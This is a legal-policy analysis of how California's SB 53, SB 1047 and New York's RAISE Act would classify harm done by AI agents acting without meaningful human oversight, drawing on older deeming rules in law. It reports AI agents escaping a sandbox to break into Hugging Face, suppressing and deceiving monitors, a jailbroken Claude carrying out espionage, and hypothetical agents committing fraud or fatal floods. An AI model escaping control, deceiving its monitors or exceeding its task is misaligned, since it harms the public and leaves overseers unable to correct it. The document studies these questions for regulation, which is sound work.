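Senator Scott Wiener believes that SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have done better than SB 53. He told Mission Local that it would have applied to the intrusion because there were several ways to trigger it. The intrusion was not a critical harm under the bill, since it caused no casualties and nowhere near $500 million in damage. But SB 1047 also required reporting of an "artificial intelligence safety incident", which it defined separately and without requiring injury or loss.

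The intrusion fits two kinds of event in that definition well. The first is a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". The users here were OpenAI's staff, who had requested attacks on test programs, not on Hugging Face. The second is a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, which fairly describes a sandbox that hundreds of agents escaped. If the models were large and expensive enough for the bill to cover them, Wiener is right that the intrusion could qualify in more than one way.

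Each route also required that the incident "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm". This is close to the element that Arnold and Llerena found hardest in SB 53. Wiener could argue that the agents had made a much larger attack more likely, because they had stolen credentials and administrator access at a company that supplies software and models to many others. OpenAI could answer that the intrusion only revealed a danger that the models' abilities had already created. The bill never became law, so no court or regulator has decided what the phrase means.

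Wiener's claim is therefore plausible but not certain, because SB 1047 would not have required the state to show deception but would still have left room for argument about risk.

SB 1047 might also have produced a report sooner. It gave developers 72 hours to notify the Attorney General after they learned of a safety incident or had enough facts to reasonably believe one had occurred. If OpenAI's discovery on July 5 had been enough to start the 72 hours, a report would have been due on July 8, three days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But the trouble that staff found on July 5 was inside OpenAI's own research systems, and an increased risk of mass casualties would have been even harder to demonstrate then.

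SB 1047's ban on dangerous releases would not have prevented the intrusion, because it did not apply to a company that was only testing its models. The bill also required annual outside audits, which Calvin argues could have helped prevent such incidents. SB 53 does not require these audits. Soon after OpenAI's disclosure, Wiener told KQED that he still thought SB 53 was strong.

### California's lawsuit

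Regardless of the reporting threshold, California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the incident and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On November 16, Bonta sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court. He accused it of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the department's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026).

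The suit relies on two older and much broader areas of law. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses OpenAI of violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices, and of being a public nuisance. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) explains that the nuisance claim accuses OpenAI of putting critical infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk. Neither article mentions a claim under SB 53. As the articles describe the two claims, Bonta would not have to show either that the agents did something that would have been a crime if a human had done it or that the damage reached a set amount.

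Bonta mainly alleges that OpenAI promised safety while it trained and tested models it knew to be dangerous. The complaint alleges that the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable and that the company ignored obvious signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI officials told Bonta's office they had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. When the office asked for details, according to the complaint, OpenAI responded with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages.

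One allegation comes close to SB 53's deception category. Bonta writes that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior", and cites the company's report in October that agents working inside it had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. This is consistent with what Cal OES told the Assembly in August, because the allegation is about OpenAI's models in general and SB 53 also requires the deception to show materially increased catastrophic risk.

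Bonta is asking the court to order OpenAI to change how it operates, give up profits from the practices at issue and restore money that others lost. He is also asking for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, so how the total penalties compare would depend heavily on how many violations a court found.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He cited the company's technical report, the independent investigation and stronger safeguards as evidence of an "extensive and transparent effort" since July, and said OpenAI would keep working with the Attorney General's office. These points bear more directly on the charge of secrecy than on the allegation that the company ignored warnings before the attack.

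A public interest law group had already sued OpenAI in September. It argued that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

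## When an AI system acts without meaningful human oversight

Nobody at OpenAI asked for the break-in at Hugging Face or knew of it while it was happening, so it is easy to classify as an act without human oversight. Most of what agents do is harder to classify, because someone usually sets the task, can check the work and may have to approve parts of it. Under SB 53, harm from theft, murder or a cyberattack falls within the autonomous-conduct clause only if this kind of human involvement was missing or was not "meaningful", which the act does not define.

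### "Limited" and "no meaningful"

The final text of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered a model acting with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision". SB 53 took this wording but changed "limited" to "no meaningful". The RAISE Act that the New York State Senate passed in June 2025 used only the phrase "no meaningful human intervention".

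None of the three texts defines "intervention", "supervision" or "oversight", so their ordinary meanings apply. Intervention means stepping in to change what is happening. Supervision means watching work as someone does it, with the authority to correct it. A driving instructor who sits beside a learner and never touches the controls supervises without intervening. Oversight is the broadest of the three and can include setting limits beforehand or checking records afterwards.

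Under the RAISE Act as passed, harm could count even if a person had watched the agent closely, as long as that person never intervened. Under SB 53, watching the agent would probably be enough to exclude the harm. In ordinary English, acting with "no" oversight, intervention or supervision means that all three are absent, so any one of them excludes the harm if it is meaningful.

SB 1047 applied "limited" to the same list. Read literally, a model acts with "limited" oversight, intervention or supervision if any one of the three is limited, so each extra noun made the clause cover more harm, whereas in SB 53 each one makes it cover less. A court might have treated SB 1047's nouns as a single idea, but even then "limited" is much easier to show than "no meaningful".

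The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection records that legislators narrowed several of SB 53's definitions to meet opponents' concerns, but it does not mention the phrase "meaningful human oversight". Summaries can hide the difference between SB 1047's clause and SB 53's. For example, the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech described SB 1047's clause as covering "unsupervised acts", which is closer to the standard that SB 53 later adopted.

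### From approving every step to leaving for the weekend

Suppose an insurance company uses an agent built on a frontier model to send its invoices. The treasurer tells the agent to improve the company's cash position by Monday, and it invents debts and tricks other insurers into paying $2 billion. A human who did this would be guilty of theft by false pretense, so whether the loss counts depends on what the treasurer was doing. The table gives the likely answers.

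| The treasurer's role | SB 1047, final | RAISE Act, as passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads and approves each invoice | Probably does not count | Probably does not count | Probably does not count |
| Approves 500 invoices at a time, unread | Counts | Probably counts | Open to argument |
| Reads the agent's log on Monday | Counts | Counts | Probably counts |
| Sets the goal and leaves | Counts | Counts | Counts |
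| Relies on a software monitor, which fails | Counts | Counts | Probably counts |

If the treasurer read each invoice and knew the debts were invented, this is ordinary theft and a prosecutor can deal with it. If the agent's forgeries fooled the treasurer, the loss probably still falls outside SB 53's clause, although nobody meant to steal. That result is awkward, because the clause exists to cover harm that no criminal caused. A regulator could argue that the loss does count, because nobody can meaningfully supervise an agent that is deceiving them, or because the agent evaded its user's control, which is a separate item in the definition.

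Setting a goal for an AI system can't count as meaningful human oversight on its own. A person starts almost every agent and tells it what to do, so if instructions were enough, the clause would cover almost nothing.

How far reading a log afterwards counts as oversight depends on timing. By Monday the money has gone, and the treasurer can only learn about it. If the agent had taken the same sum over a month and the treasurer had read the log every evening, the treasurer would have had about thirty chances to stop the agent, and reading the log would look much more like oversight.

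### How closely people check agents

The treasurer who approves invoices unread is the most realistic of these cases. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the requested actions are probably safe, so the figure doesn't by itself show that people have stopped reading the prompts.

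An experiment in the same article is better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most such prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with none of their own projects at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. But Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, agrees that "confirmation fatigue is real" and that constant requests for approval do not produce safe behaviour.

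The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before it starts work. A person who considers one plan carefully may have more control than one who approves 200 commands, so the number of approvals is a poor measure of oversight.

Experienced users supervise agents differently from new ones, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers late 2025 and early 2026. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. (A turn is the agent's work between two user messages, and the median turn lasts about 45 seconds.) Anthropic concludes that effective oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters". On that view, a user who has turned off approvals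 but is still watching the screen is overseeing the agent.

AI agents tend to have less human oversight on harder tasks. Among actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, 87% of those on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% of those on complex tasks. These figures are rough because Claude classified the actions and could not detect any review that happened outside the records it had. By the summer of 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether.

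All this evidence comes from one company, and much of it concerns programmers. A bank or a power company might watch its agents more closely. Still, the experiment makes it hard to assume that a person who clicked "approve" had considered what they were approving.

### Oversight that existed and oversight that worked

If oversight counted only when it worked, the condition would exclude almost no catastrophes, because working oversight would normally have prevented them. But a company could exclude any disaster from the clause by adding an approval button if oversight only had to exist formally. Privacy law has faced the same problem with automated decisions about people, such as whom to hire, and has settled on a standard between these two.

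The UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Chambers and Partners' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* explains that this involvement must be active and genuine. A human must have the authority to change the outcome and be able to influence the decision before it takes effect.

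California's own privacy regulations are more precise. As the National Law Review summarises them, a person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the system's output, review and analyse it, and have the authority to change the decision. These rules don't apply to SB 53, but a regulator could borrow their test. The treasurer who approved invoices without reading them would fail it because they reviewed nothing, while one who read every invoice and was fooled would probably pass. Someone who read the log on Monday would fail the British test, because the payments had already gone out.

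Even a detailed test leaves room for disagreement. A draft impact assessment by the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO (2026), reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

Under both sets of privacy rules, meaningful oversight depends on what the person could do and did, and a careful reviewer can still make a mistake. The same test helps when a monitor fails. A treasurer can oversee an agent through software that raises an alarm, just as a guard can oversee a building through cameras. If the software misses the fraud, the treasurer has no chance to act, so there was no meaningful oversight of those payments. The same is true if nobody switches the monitor on, as with the reasoning monitor that OpenAI did not run on its July tests. But if the treasurer looks at an alarm and decides to ignore it, a human did oversee the agent, though badly.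 The loss would then fall outside the clause, even though the treasurer is more to blame than in the other two cases.

SB 53 requires the oversight to be human, so another AI system cannot supply it. This matters more now that software does much of the checking. Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have started in "auto mode", in which a classifier reviews each action. The user takes over the reviewing only if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, though the agent can also ask the user for permission. In a test by Anthropic, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the company's experiment.

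A company that replaces tired human reviewers with such a classifier therefore makes its agent safer and also makes any remaining harm more likely to fall within the clause. That is reasonable if the clause is meant to classify harm rather than judge how careful the company was, but it gives companies a small incentive to keep a human clicking "approve" for appearance's sake.

### How much the word "meaningful" should demand

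Under a strict reading, human involvement would count as meaningful only if it included real scrutiny, so the clause would cover more harm. The best argument for this reading is that "meaningful" has to exclude some kinds of involvement, and approving actions without reading them is the obvious candidate. SB 53's findings list loss of control as a danger, and a company whose staff approve hundreds of actions unread has little control over its agent, whatever its procedures. The strict reading would also impose little burden, because it would mainly require developers to assess and report more events.

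The drafting history supports a loose reading, under which almost any real human role would count as meaningful oversight. SB 1047 and the July 2025 draft of SB 53 both used "limited", which the legislature replaced with "no meaningful". If weak oversight still amounts to none, that change had no effect. A treasurer who approves invoices in bulk but could stop any of them seems to be a good example of limited oversight.

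The loose reading is also easier to apply, because a developer has 15 days to report an incident and may know little about what its customer's staff were doing. Anthropic acknowledges that an agent that seems to act alone may have human reviewers the company cannot see. A developer can often find out whether a person had to approve an action, but not whether that person read what they were approving.

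The most workable test is probably whether someone had the information, time and authority to prevent the harmful act, and used them to make a decision. This would fit the change in wording from "limited", since a person who reviews only the important steps would still count as overseeing the agent. A company could not rely on approvals if nobody read what was being approved. However, the test would not address a supervisor who wants the harm to happen.

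### The supervised criminal

In September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code to attack roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the hackers, who got into a handful of their targets. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The hackers had persuaded Claude to take part by posing as employees of a security firm running defensive tests.

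Humans chose the targets and made the important decisions. They approved the move from scouting a network to attacking it, the use of stolen credentials to go further into it, and the final choice of what data to take. In a shorter announcement, Anthropic estimated that humans made perhaps four to six such decisions per campaign. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, and an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

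Anthropic's own descriptions differ on how much humans oversaw the attacks. One heading in the full report refers to autonomous operations "with human supervision", but its opening summary refers to "minimal human oversight". The Decoder's *Anthropic uncovers first large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack targeting 30 organizations* reports that Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, said the attacks ran with essentially the click of a button and little human interaction afterwards.

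The campaign was espionage, and Anthropic reports no damage approaching $1 billion. Suppose a similar one did cause that much. The operators understood and reviewed what Claude had found and could stop the attack, so they would pass the test for human involvement in California's privacy rules. Their supervision would probably exclude the attack from the SB 53 clause. The same attack would have counted if they had entered a list of targets and left Claude to run it unsupervised.

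The item on models that evade control probably wouldn't apply, because although the hackers got around Anthropic's safeguards, Claude did what its users told it to do. The developer of a model used in a closely supervised billion-dollar attack might therefore have no duty to report the attack to Cal OES.

Judging oversight action by action, instead of across the whole campaign, could narrow the gap. In another of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent two to six hours inside a database and created a hidden account for later access before an operator reviewed its work. If most of the damage came through that account, a regulator could argue that nobody had supervised the conduct that led to it. The argument fails if the operator approved the damaging step, as these operators did with the final theft of data.

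A criminal directing a crime can provide "supervision", since the word doesn't imply trying to prevent harm and a gang leader can supervise a robbery. "Oversight" arguably does imply it, which is a natural meaning of the word in a safety law. But under SB 53, any one of oversight, intervention or supervision is enough to show meaningful human involvement.

California's earlier texts did not have this gap for cyberattacks. SB 1047 covered a model "conducting, or providing precise instructions for conducting" attacks on critical infrastructure, regardless of who was supervising it. SB 53 created the gap by moving cyberattacks from a separate item into the autonomous-conduct clause, and New York and Illinois later copied the wording. New York's first RAISE Act already had a similar gap, because it had no separate item for cyberattacks and excluded conduct in which a human meaningfully intervened.

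The gap for cyberattacks directed by humans looks more like a side effect of merging two items in the definition than a considered choice. The drafters may have thought that computer crime law already dealt with human hackers. But criminal law also deals with people who build biological weapons, and SB 53 still covers a model that helps them, whether or not a human oversees the model. A legislature could close the gap by listing cyberattacks separately again, and could keep the definition narrow by limiting that item to attacks on critical infrastructure, as SB 1047 did.

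## Older laws that treat an act as if someone else had done it

If an agent acted without meaningful oversight, whoever applies SB 53 must next imagine that a human did what the agent did, unless it was a cyberattack. Lawyers call this a deeming rule, or legal fiction, which treats something as true for a set purpose although everyone knows it is not. Such rules are common, and several older ones also involve pretending that a different kind of person did something, or that it happened somewhere else. These older rules are a useful guide to how a court might read the crime comparison.

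### What the comparison keeps and what it changes

Suppose an AI agent controls the gates of a dam for an electricity company. One night it opens all of them at once, and the flood kills 80 people at a campsite downstream. The crime comparison replaces the agent with a human operator and keeps the act, the result and the setting the same.

SB 53 describes the imagined operator only through the words "if the conduct had been committed by a human". Whether that operator is a murderer depends on knowledge, purpose and capacity, which the statute doesn't specify. The agent may have had a map that showed the campsite but never opened the file, so it is unclear whether the operator should be treated as knowing about the campsite. The operator's purpose might have been to drown the campers, to sell more electricity or to save the dam from a rising reservoir. Capacity matters because a nine-year-old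 operator might not be guilty of anything. The imagined human is presumably a sane adult, but the text doesn't say so.

The operator's legal duties matter too, especially if the agent causes the flood by failing to close the gates. Criminal law rarely punishes people for doing nothing unless they had a duty to act. An employee in charge of the gates might be guilty of homicide for leaving them open, while a hiker who walked past the control room would not be. Similarly, taking money is usually theft only if the owner has not agreed to it.

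Even keeping the timing fixed in the comparison can cause trouble, because the imagined human operator may have much less usable information than the agent had. An agent can process thousands of sensor readings in the second before it acts, but a human given the same readings and the same second would understand almost none of them.

### Moving the act to another place

The simplest deeming rules change only the location of the act. The federal definition of international terrorism, in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *§2331. Definitions* (2017), includes violent or dangerous acts that would be crimes "if committed within the jurisdiction of the United States". A court can treat a bombing in Lisbon as if it had happened in Ohio, with the same bomber and the same intentions.

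OpenJurist's *18 USC 2331* sets out two further conditions in the definition. The acts must occur mainly outside the United States or cross national boundaries. They must also "appear to be intended" to intimidate civilians, or to influence a government by means such as coercion or assassination. A drafter might find this phrase useful for AI, because an observer can judge how an act appears without proving what anyone privately thought. But any mental state that the underlying crime requires must still be proved.

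California has several rules of this kind. One, in Public.Law's *Penal Code section 27*, applies to people who steal something elsewhere and bring it into the state. Like SB 53, it uses a closed list, which covers only acts that would be larceny, carjacking, robbery or embezzlement in California.

Another rule increases the sentence for murder if the defendant has a prior murder conviction. An out-of-state offence "shall be deemed murder" for this purpose if it would be punishable as murder in California. In the Supreme Court of California's *People v. Trevino*, the defendant had received life without parole for a 1996 killing because he already had a murder conviction from Texas. He was 15 when he committed the Texas murder. His age complicates the comparison, because the statute treats the Texas killing as if it had happened in California without specifying whether California's rules on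 trying 15-year-olds as adults also apply.

A court making this kind of comparison still has to examine what the real offender did. Justia's *California v. Carothers* summarises a 2017 case about an inmate who wanted a shorter sentence and also had a murder conviction from Texas. The appeals court held that the conviction would disqualify the inmate only if the same crime would have done so in California. Texas defines murder differently, so the crime might not have been murder in California.

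### Changing the offender's age

Federal juvenile law is much closer to SB 53's wording. The U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Sec. 5031* (2023) defines juvenile delinquency as a violation of federal law by someone under 18 "which would have been a crime if committed by an adult". Congress adopted this wording in 1974, replacing a definition that excluded offences punishable by death or life imprisonment and made no comparison with adults.

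The similarity is a little misleading, because the comparison with an adult sets aside only the child's age. A prosecutor must still prove what the child did, knew and intended. Suppose a 15-year-old posts a parcel for her cousin without knowing that it contains cocaine. An adult who knew no more than she did would not be guilty of drug trafficking, so she is not delinquent either.

A Congressional Research Service report, *Juvenile Delinquents and Federal Criminal Law*, explains that juveniles in delinquency proceedings have no right to a grand jury indictment, a public trial or a jury, but that their constitutional rights are otherwise much like those of adults on trial. According to appeals court decisions cited by the legal reference site Norton Tooby, the outcome is a finding about the young person's status, not a criminal conviction. The autonomous-conduct clause likewise classifies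 conduct without convicting anyone.

According to the Santa Clara County Public Defender's *Under 14 years old*, California presumes that a child under 14 cannot commit a crime unless the child knew at the time that the act was wrong. Before interviewing a child, probation officers must consider whether the child understands the difference between right and wrong.

In 1994 Congress added violations of section 922(x), which restricts juveniles' possession of handguns, to the federal definition. Most adults may own a handgun, so a comparison with an adult would have missed these violations. Such a comparison only works for wrongs that the imagined substitute could also commit. SB 53 addresses the same limitation for AI by listing a model's evasion of control separately, since no human crime corresponds to it.

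### Compensating victims when nobody can be guilty

Laws that compensate victims of crime have to cover harm done by attackers who cannot be guilty, because a victim needs help whether or not the attacker was sane. California's definition, in FindLaw's *California Code, Government Code*, covers anything that would be a misdemeanor or felony if "committed in California by a competent adult". It substitutes a hypothetical place and actor for the real ones. Public.Law's *Penal Code section 679.01*, which is in a part of the code on victims' and witnesses' rights, applies the same "competent adult" test to acts within the state. The compensation law also counts terrorism against Californians under the federal definition, so a claim for a bombing abroad could involve one deeming rule inside another.

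The word "competent" changes more than the word "adult" does. Suppose a man in a psychotic episode pushes a woman off a ferry because he believes she is on fire. A competent adult who believed this would be trying to save her life and would not be guilty of assault. The woman has a claim only if the imagined adult lacks the delusion as well as the illness, and so pushes her even though he sees an ordinary passenger.

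A law meant to help victims probably has to remove the delusion, though the statute doesn't say so. An AI agent raises the same difficulty when it acts on a false belief, or something like one. Suppose the dam agent opened the gates because it misread a sensor and calculated that the dam was about to burst. The result of the comparison then depends on whether the imagined human operator makes the same mistake.

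Britain's more explicit scheme, the Ministry of Justice's *The Criminal Injuries Compensation Scheme 2012* (2012), normally counts an act as a crime of violence only if someone did it "either intentionally or recklessly". In exceptional cases, officials can waive this requirement for an attacker who could not form the necessary mental element because of insanity. They can also count an act by a child too young for criminal responsibility, but only if the child "in fact understood the consequences of their actions".

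The reasoning behind this policy goes back to at least 1966, when the Home Secretary, Roy Jenkins, told Parliament that the government had never meant to exclude injuries solely because the person who caused them "could not be held responsible under the criminal law" (Hansard, *HC Deb 04 August 1966 vol 733 cc154-5W*). Much the same reasoning supports the autonomous-conduct clause, since a death is just as serious when its cause lacked a guilty mind.

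But the British scheme is not as generous to people injured by animals. It covers them only if someone used the animal "with intent to cause injury to a person". The Upper Tribunal's *Criminal Injuries Compensation Authority, R (on the application of) v First-Tier Tribunal* (2025) concerned a woman attacked by an Alsatian on a cycle path in Stoke-on-Trent. The dog was unmuzzled and on a lead at least eight feet long. It bit her arm and would not let go, and she broke her wrist pulling free. A lower tribunal found in her favour, partly because the dog had bitten a man on the same path a few months earlier and its walker knew it was dangerous.

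The Upper Tribunal overturned the decision and ordered a new hearing. The lower tribunal had relied on the offence of having a dog dangerously out of control, which requires neither intention nor recklessness. It had also failed to explain adequately why it thought anyone had used the dog with intent to injure.

A human who bit a stranger's arm would obviously be guilty of assault, but neither tribunal considered that comparison. The British scheme requires a guilty human behind an animal's attack. SB 53 does almost the reverse, because it compares the agent's own conduct with a human's, and the clause does not cover the harm if a human closely supervised the agent.

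### Driverless vehicles

Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle that is driving itself commits a "traffic infraction" if it does anything that would be an offence "were an individual in control of it", or that would make a driver liable to a road traffic penalty charge. As of July 20, 2026, the government had not yet brought this section into force.

The act also covers the imagined driver's mental state, whereas SB 53 does not address mental state. For offences, the rule requires assuming that "nothing can be proved about the mental state" of the imagined driver. A self-driving car that runs a red light therefore commits an infraction, because a prosecutor could convict a human driver without proving the driver's mental state. A car that swerves onto a pavement and kills a pedestrian may commit a driving infraction, but it could not commit murder under this rule, because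 murder requires proof of intent.

Each vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company that is responsible for how it drives. According to the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024), the government can fine this company if the vehicle commits an infraction, unless the infraction was wholly the fault of a separate licensed operator. Under *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), another part of the act, a person who sits in the driving seat while the car drives itself commits no offence arising from how it drives. That person remains responsible for matters such as insurance and children's seat belts, and loses the immunity if they fail to take over in time when the car signals that they must.

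Officials will use the comparison both before and after an accident. They can authorise a vehicle only if it can drive safely and legally, and the Department for Transport explains that "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing an infraction. SB 53's definition likewise covers both future risks and past events.

California's *Vehicle Code section 38752*, as published by Public.Law, instead refers directly to a violation "by an autonomous vehicle", so a police officer does not have to imagine a human driver. An officer who sees an apparent violation can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", which must identify the alleged violation, its date, time and location, and the licence plate. The notice goes to the manufacturer, according to a memo from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026).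 Before the rules took effect on July 1, 2026, driverless cars that broke traffic rules had "gotten away with it", according to a Los Angeles Times story in the Miami Herald (2026).

A notice is neither a conviction nor a fine, and critics object that the underlying law, AB 1777, doesn't specify what happens to a company that receives one, according to the trucking publication Land Line. The department has said that it will investigate each notice and may restrict, suspend or revoke the permit of a manufacturer that cannot fix the problem, according to The Washington Times (2026). It has restricted a company's operations, barring Waymo's driverless taxis from freeways after some of them drove through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026).

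Other vehicle laws define who or what counts as the operator. California's definition, in AGORA's *California AB 1777 (Autonomous vehicles)*, covers the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, whoever caused the technology to engage. A 2017 Texas law treated the owner of the automated driving system as the operator for the purpose of assessing compliance with traffic laws. Florida's statute deems the system itself to be the operator while it is engaged.

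These laws designate an operator where traffic law requires one, but they don't attribute knowledge or purpose to that operator. That is rarely a problem for speeding or running a red light. A similar law for the dam agent could make the electricity company its operator, which would help decide who pays for the flood, but not whether the flood was murder.

### Companies and human instruments

Corporate crime is the best-known example of the law finding guilt in something that has no mind of its own. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes how American law came to do this. In 1909, in a case against the New York Central railroad, the Supreme Court upheld criminal liability for companies. Courts can hold a company responsible for what employees do within the scope of their jobs, and can attribute the intent of senior officers to the company. Some courts have gone further,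 as in a 1987 case against the Bank of New England, where a federal appeals court allowed a jury to add together what different employees knew and treat the total as the bank's knowledge.

In all these cases, a prosecutor proves what human employees did and what they knew or intended, and the law then attributes this to the company. SB 53 works in the other direction, treating the act of something non-human as if a person had done it. If a court treated an AI agent as an employee, it could attribute the agent's acts to the company, but it would still have to find an intention to go with them.

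Mukherjee and Chang also discuss the much older Roman law of slavery. Enslaved people in ancient Rome had no legal personhood, but many managed property and traded with it. The master was fully liable for a deal that he had ordered. For other deals, his liability was limited to the value of the property he had entrusted to the enslaved person. AI agents have no legal personhood either, but it is unclear whether they can intend anything, which was not in doubt for enslaved people.

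Innocent agency covers crimes that a person commits through someone who is not guilty. If a man gives a courier poison, says it is medicine, and the patient dies, the man is guilty of murder just as if he had delivered the poison himself, because he had the guilty mind even though the courier did the outward act.

Section 2(b) of the federal criminal code is a version of this rule that contains its own crime comparison. It applies to anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" if the act would be an offence if that person or someone else did it directly. The word "willfully" means that a real person must have willed the act. If a manager orders an AI agent to cause a train crash, this rule can make the manager guilty of whatever federal crime the crash amounts to. The rule doesn't apply if the manager only asks for more track time and the agent causes a crash to get it, because no person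 willed the crash.

### The closest precedent

The table compares these rules with SB 53's clause.

| Rule | What it changes | What someone must still establish |
|---|---|---|
| International terrorism; California's rules on out-of-state crimes | The place | The real offender's act and mental state |
| Federal juvenile delinquency | The offender's age | The juvenile's act and mental state |
| California victim compensation | The place, and the attacker's age and competence | The act; how many of the attacker's real beliefs matter is unclear |
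| British injury compensation, insane attacker | The mental state, which officials can waive | The violent act |
| British traffic infractions | A human driver replaces the vehicle's own control | What the vehicle did |
| Corporate crime | The company answers for its employees | The employees' acts and mental state |
| Innocent agency | The person behind the act replaces the one who did it | The mental state of the person behind it |
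| SB 53's crime comparison | A human replaces the AI system | What the system did; the text does not settle what else |

The British traffic-infraction rule is the closest precedent. It puts an imaginary human in place of a machine, applies to predicted as well as past conduct, and does not convict the machine of anything. But Parliament could leave out the driver's mental state because so many traffic offences do not require a guilty mind. Murder, assault, extortion and theft all require one. If nothing could be proved about the imagined human's mental state under SB 53, none of these four crimes would ever count and the clause would cover only cyberattacks, which California's legislature is very unlikely to have intended.

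The June 2024 drafts of SB 1047 made the opposite assumption, that the imagined human had whatever mental state the crime required. The British scheme similarly counts violence by insane attackers without proof of a guilty mind. Either approach could serve as a model for an AI safety law, but SB 53 adopts neither.

This choice doesn't arise under most of the older rules, because they start with a real person and change one fact about that person or where they acted. Evidence of what a bomber or a 15-year-old wanted, such as messages to friends, is just as useful after the change. But when an AI agent is replaced with a human, there are no human beliefs or intentions to carry over. A developer's lawyer could still cite the juvenile statute to argue that "if committed by" has traditionally preserved the real actor's state of mind. A regulator who accepted that argument for an AI agent would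 have to either find something like intent in the software or conclude that theft and murder by an unsupervised agent can never count.

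## Which crimes count

The comparison with an imagined human also depends on which crimes count. SB 53 counts only four listed crimes, while SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act counted every sufficiently blameworthy crime in a state's criminal code. SB 53's list is much narrower and looks clearer, but some of that clarity disappears in practice because the law defines neither the crimes it names nor the word "cyberattack".

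### The four named crimes

California's criminal law is the natural place to look for the meaning of crimes named in a California act. The table lists the main elements of each crime in simplified form and splits theft into its two most relevant kinds.

| Crime | Outward act | State of mind | What an agent might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | Unlawfully killing someone | Intent to kill, or knowing and disregarding a danger to life | Vent toxic gas over a town to keep a factory running, after predicting deaths |
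| Assault | Attempting a violent injury, with the present ability to inflict it | Knowing the facts that make physical force on someone the probable result | Drive forklifts at pickets to clear a gate |
| Extortion | Obtaining property or something else of value through wrongful force or fear | Intent to obtain it that way | Encrypt a port's cargo records and demand payment |
| Theft by taking | Taking someone's property without consent | Intent to deprive the owner of it permanently, or of most of its value | Move customers' deposits into an account it controls |
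| Theft by false pretense | Getting the owner to hand over property by lying | Intent to defraud | Sell the same cargo of oil to forty buyers |

Murder requires "malice aforethought", according to Justia's *CA Penal Code § 187* (2024), but this doesn't require hatred or planning. The California Supreme Court explained in *People v. Taylor* that malice can be express, when the killer means to kill, or implied, when death results from an intentional act that is naturally dangerous to life. For implied malice, the killer must also know of the danger and ignore it, which Shouse Law Group, a California law firm, calls "a conscious disregard for human life".

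The defendant in *Taylor* shot a pregnant woman, and the court upheld his conviction for murdering the fetus although nothing showed he knew she was pregnant. A killer can therefore be guilty of murder without knowing who the victims are. A human in the dam agent's place could be guilty even if they never opened the map that showed the campsite, as long as they knew the flood would endanger whoever was downstream.

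Assault is the only one of the four crimes aimed at injury short of death. The attacker does not need to want to hurt anyone, but the California Supreme Court's *People v. Williams* requires "actual knowledge" of the facts that make physical force the probable result. Facts the attacker should have known are not enough. If an agent sends a forklift through a closed door without detecting the people behind it, a human who did the same knowing only what the agent knew would not be guilty of assault.

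The "present ability" requirement is hard to apply to harm at a distance. In the California Supreme Court's *People v. Chance* (2008), a man with a loaded gun but no bullet in the firing chamber waited for a police officer, who came up behind him instead. The court still found a present ability to injure, because he had put himself in a position to strike and only a few quick steps remained. An AI agent that alters the recipe at a drug factory may injure thousands of people three weeks later, and it is much harder to say that the agent had a present ability to injure them when it made the change.

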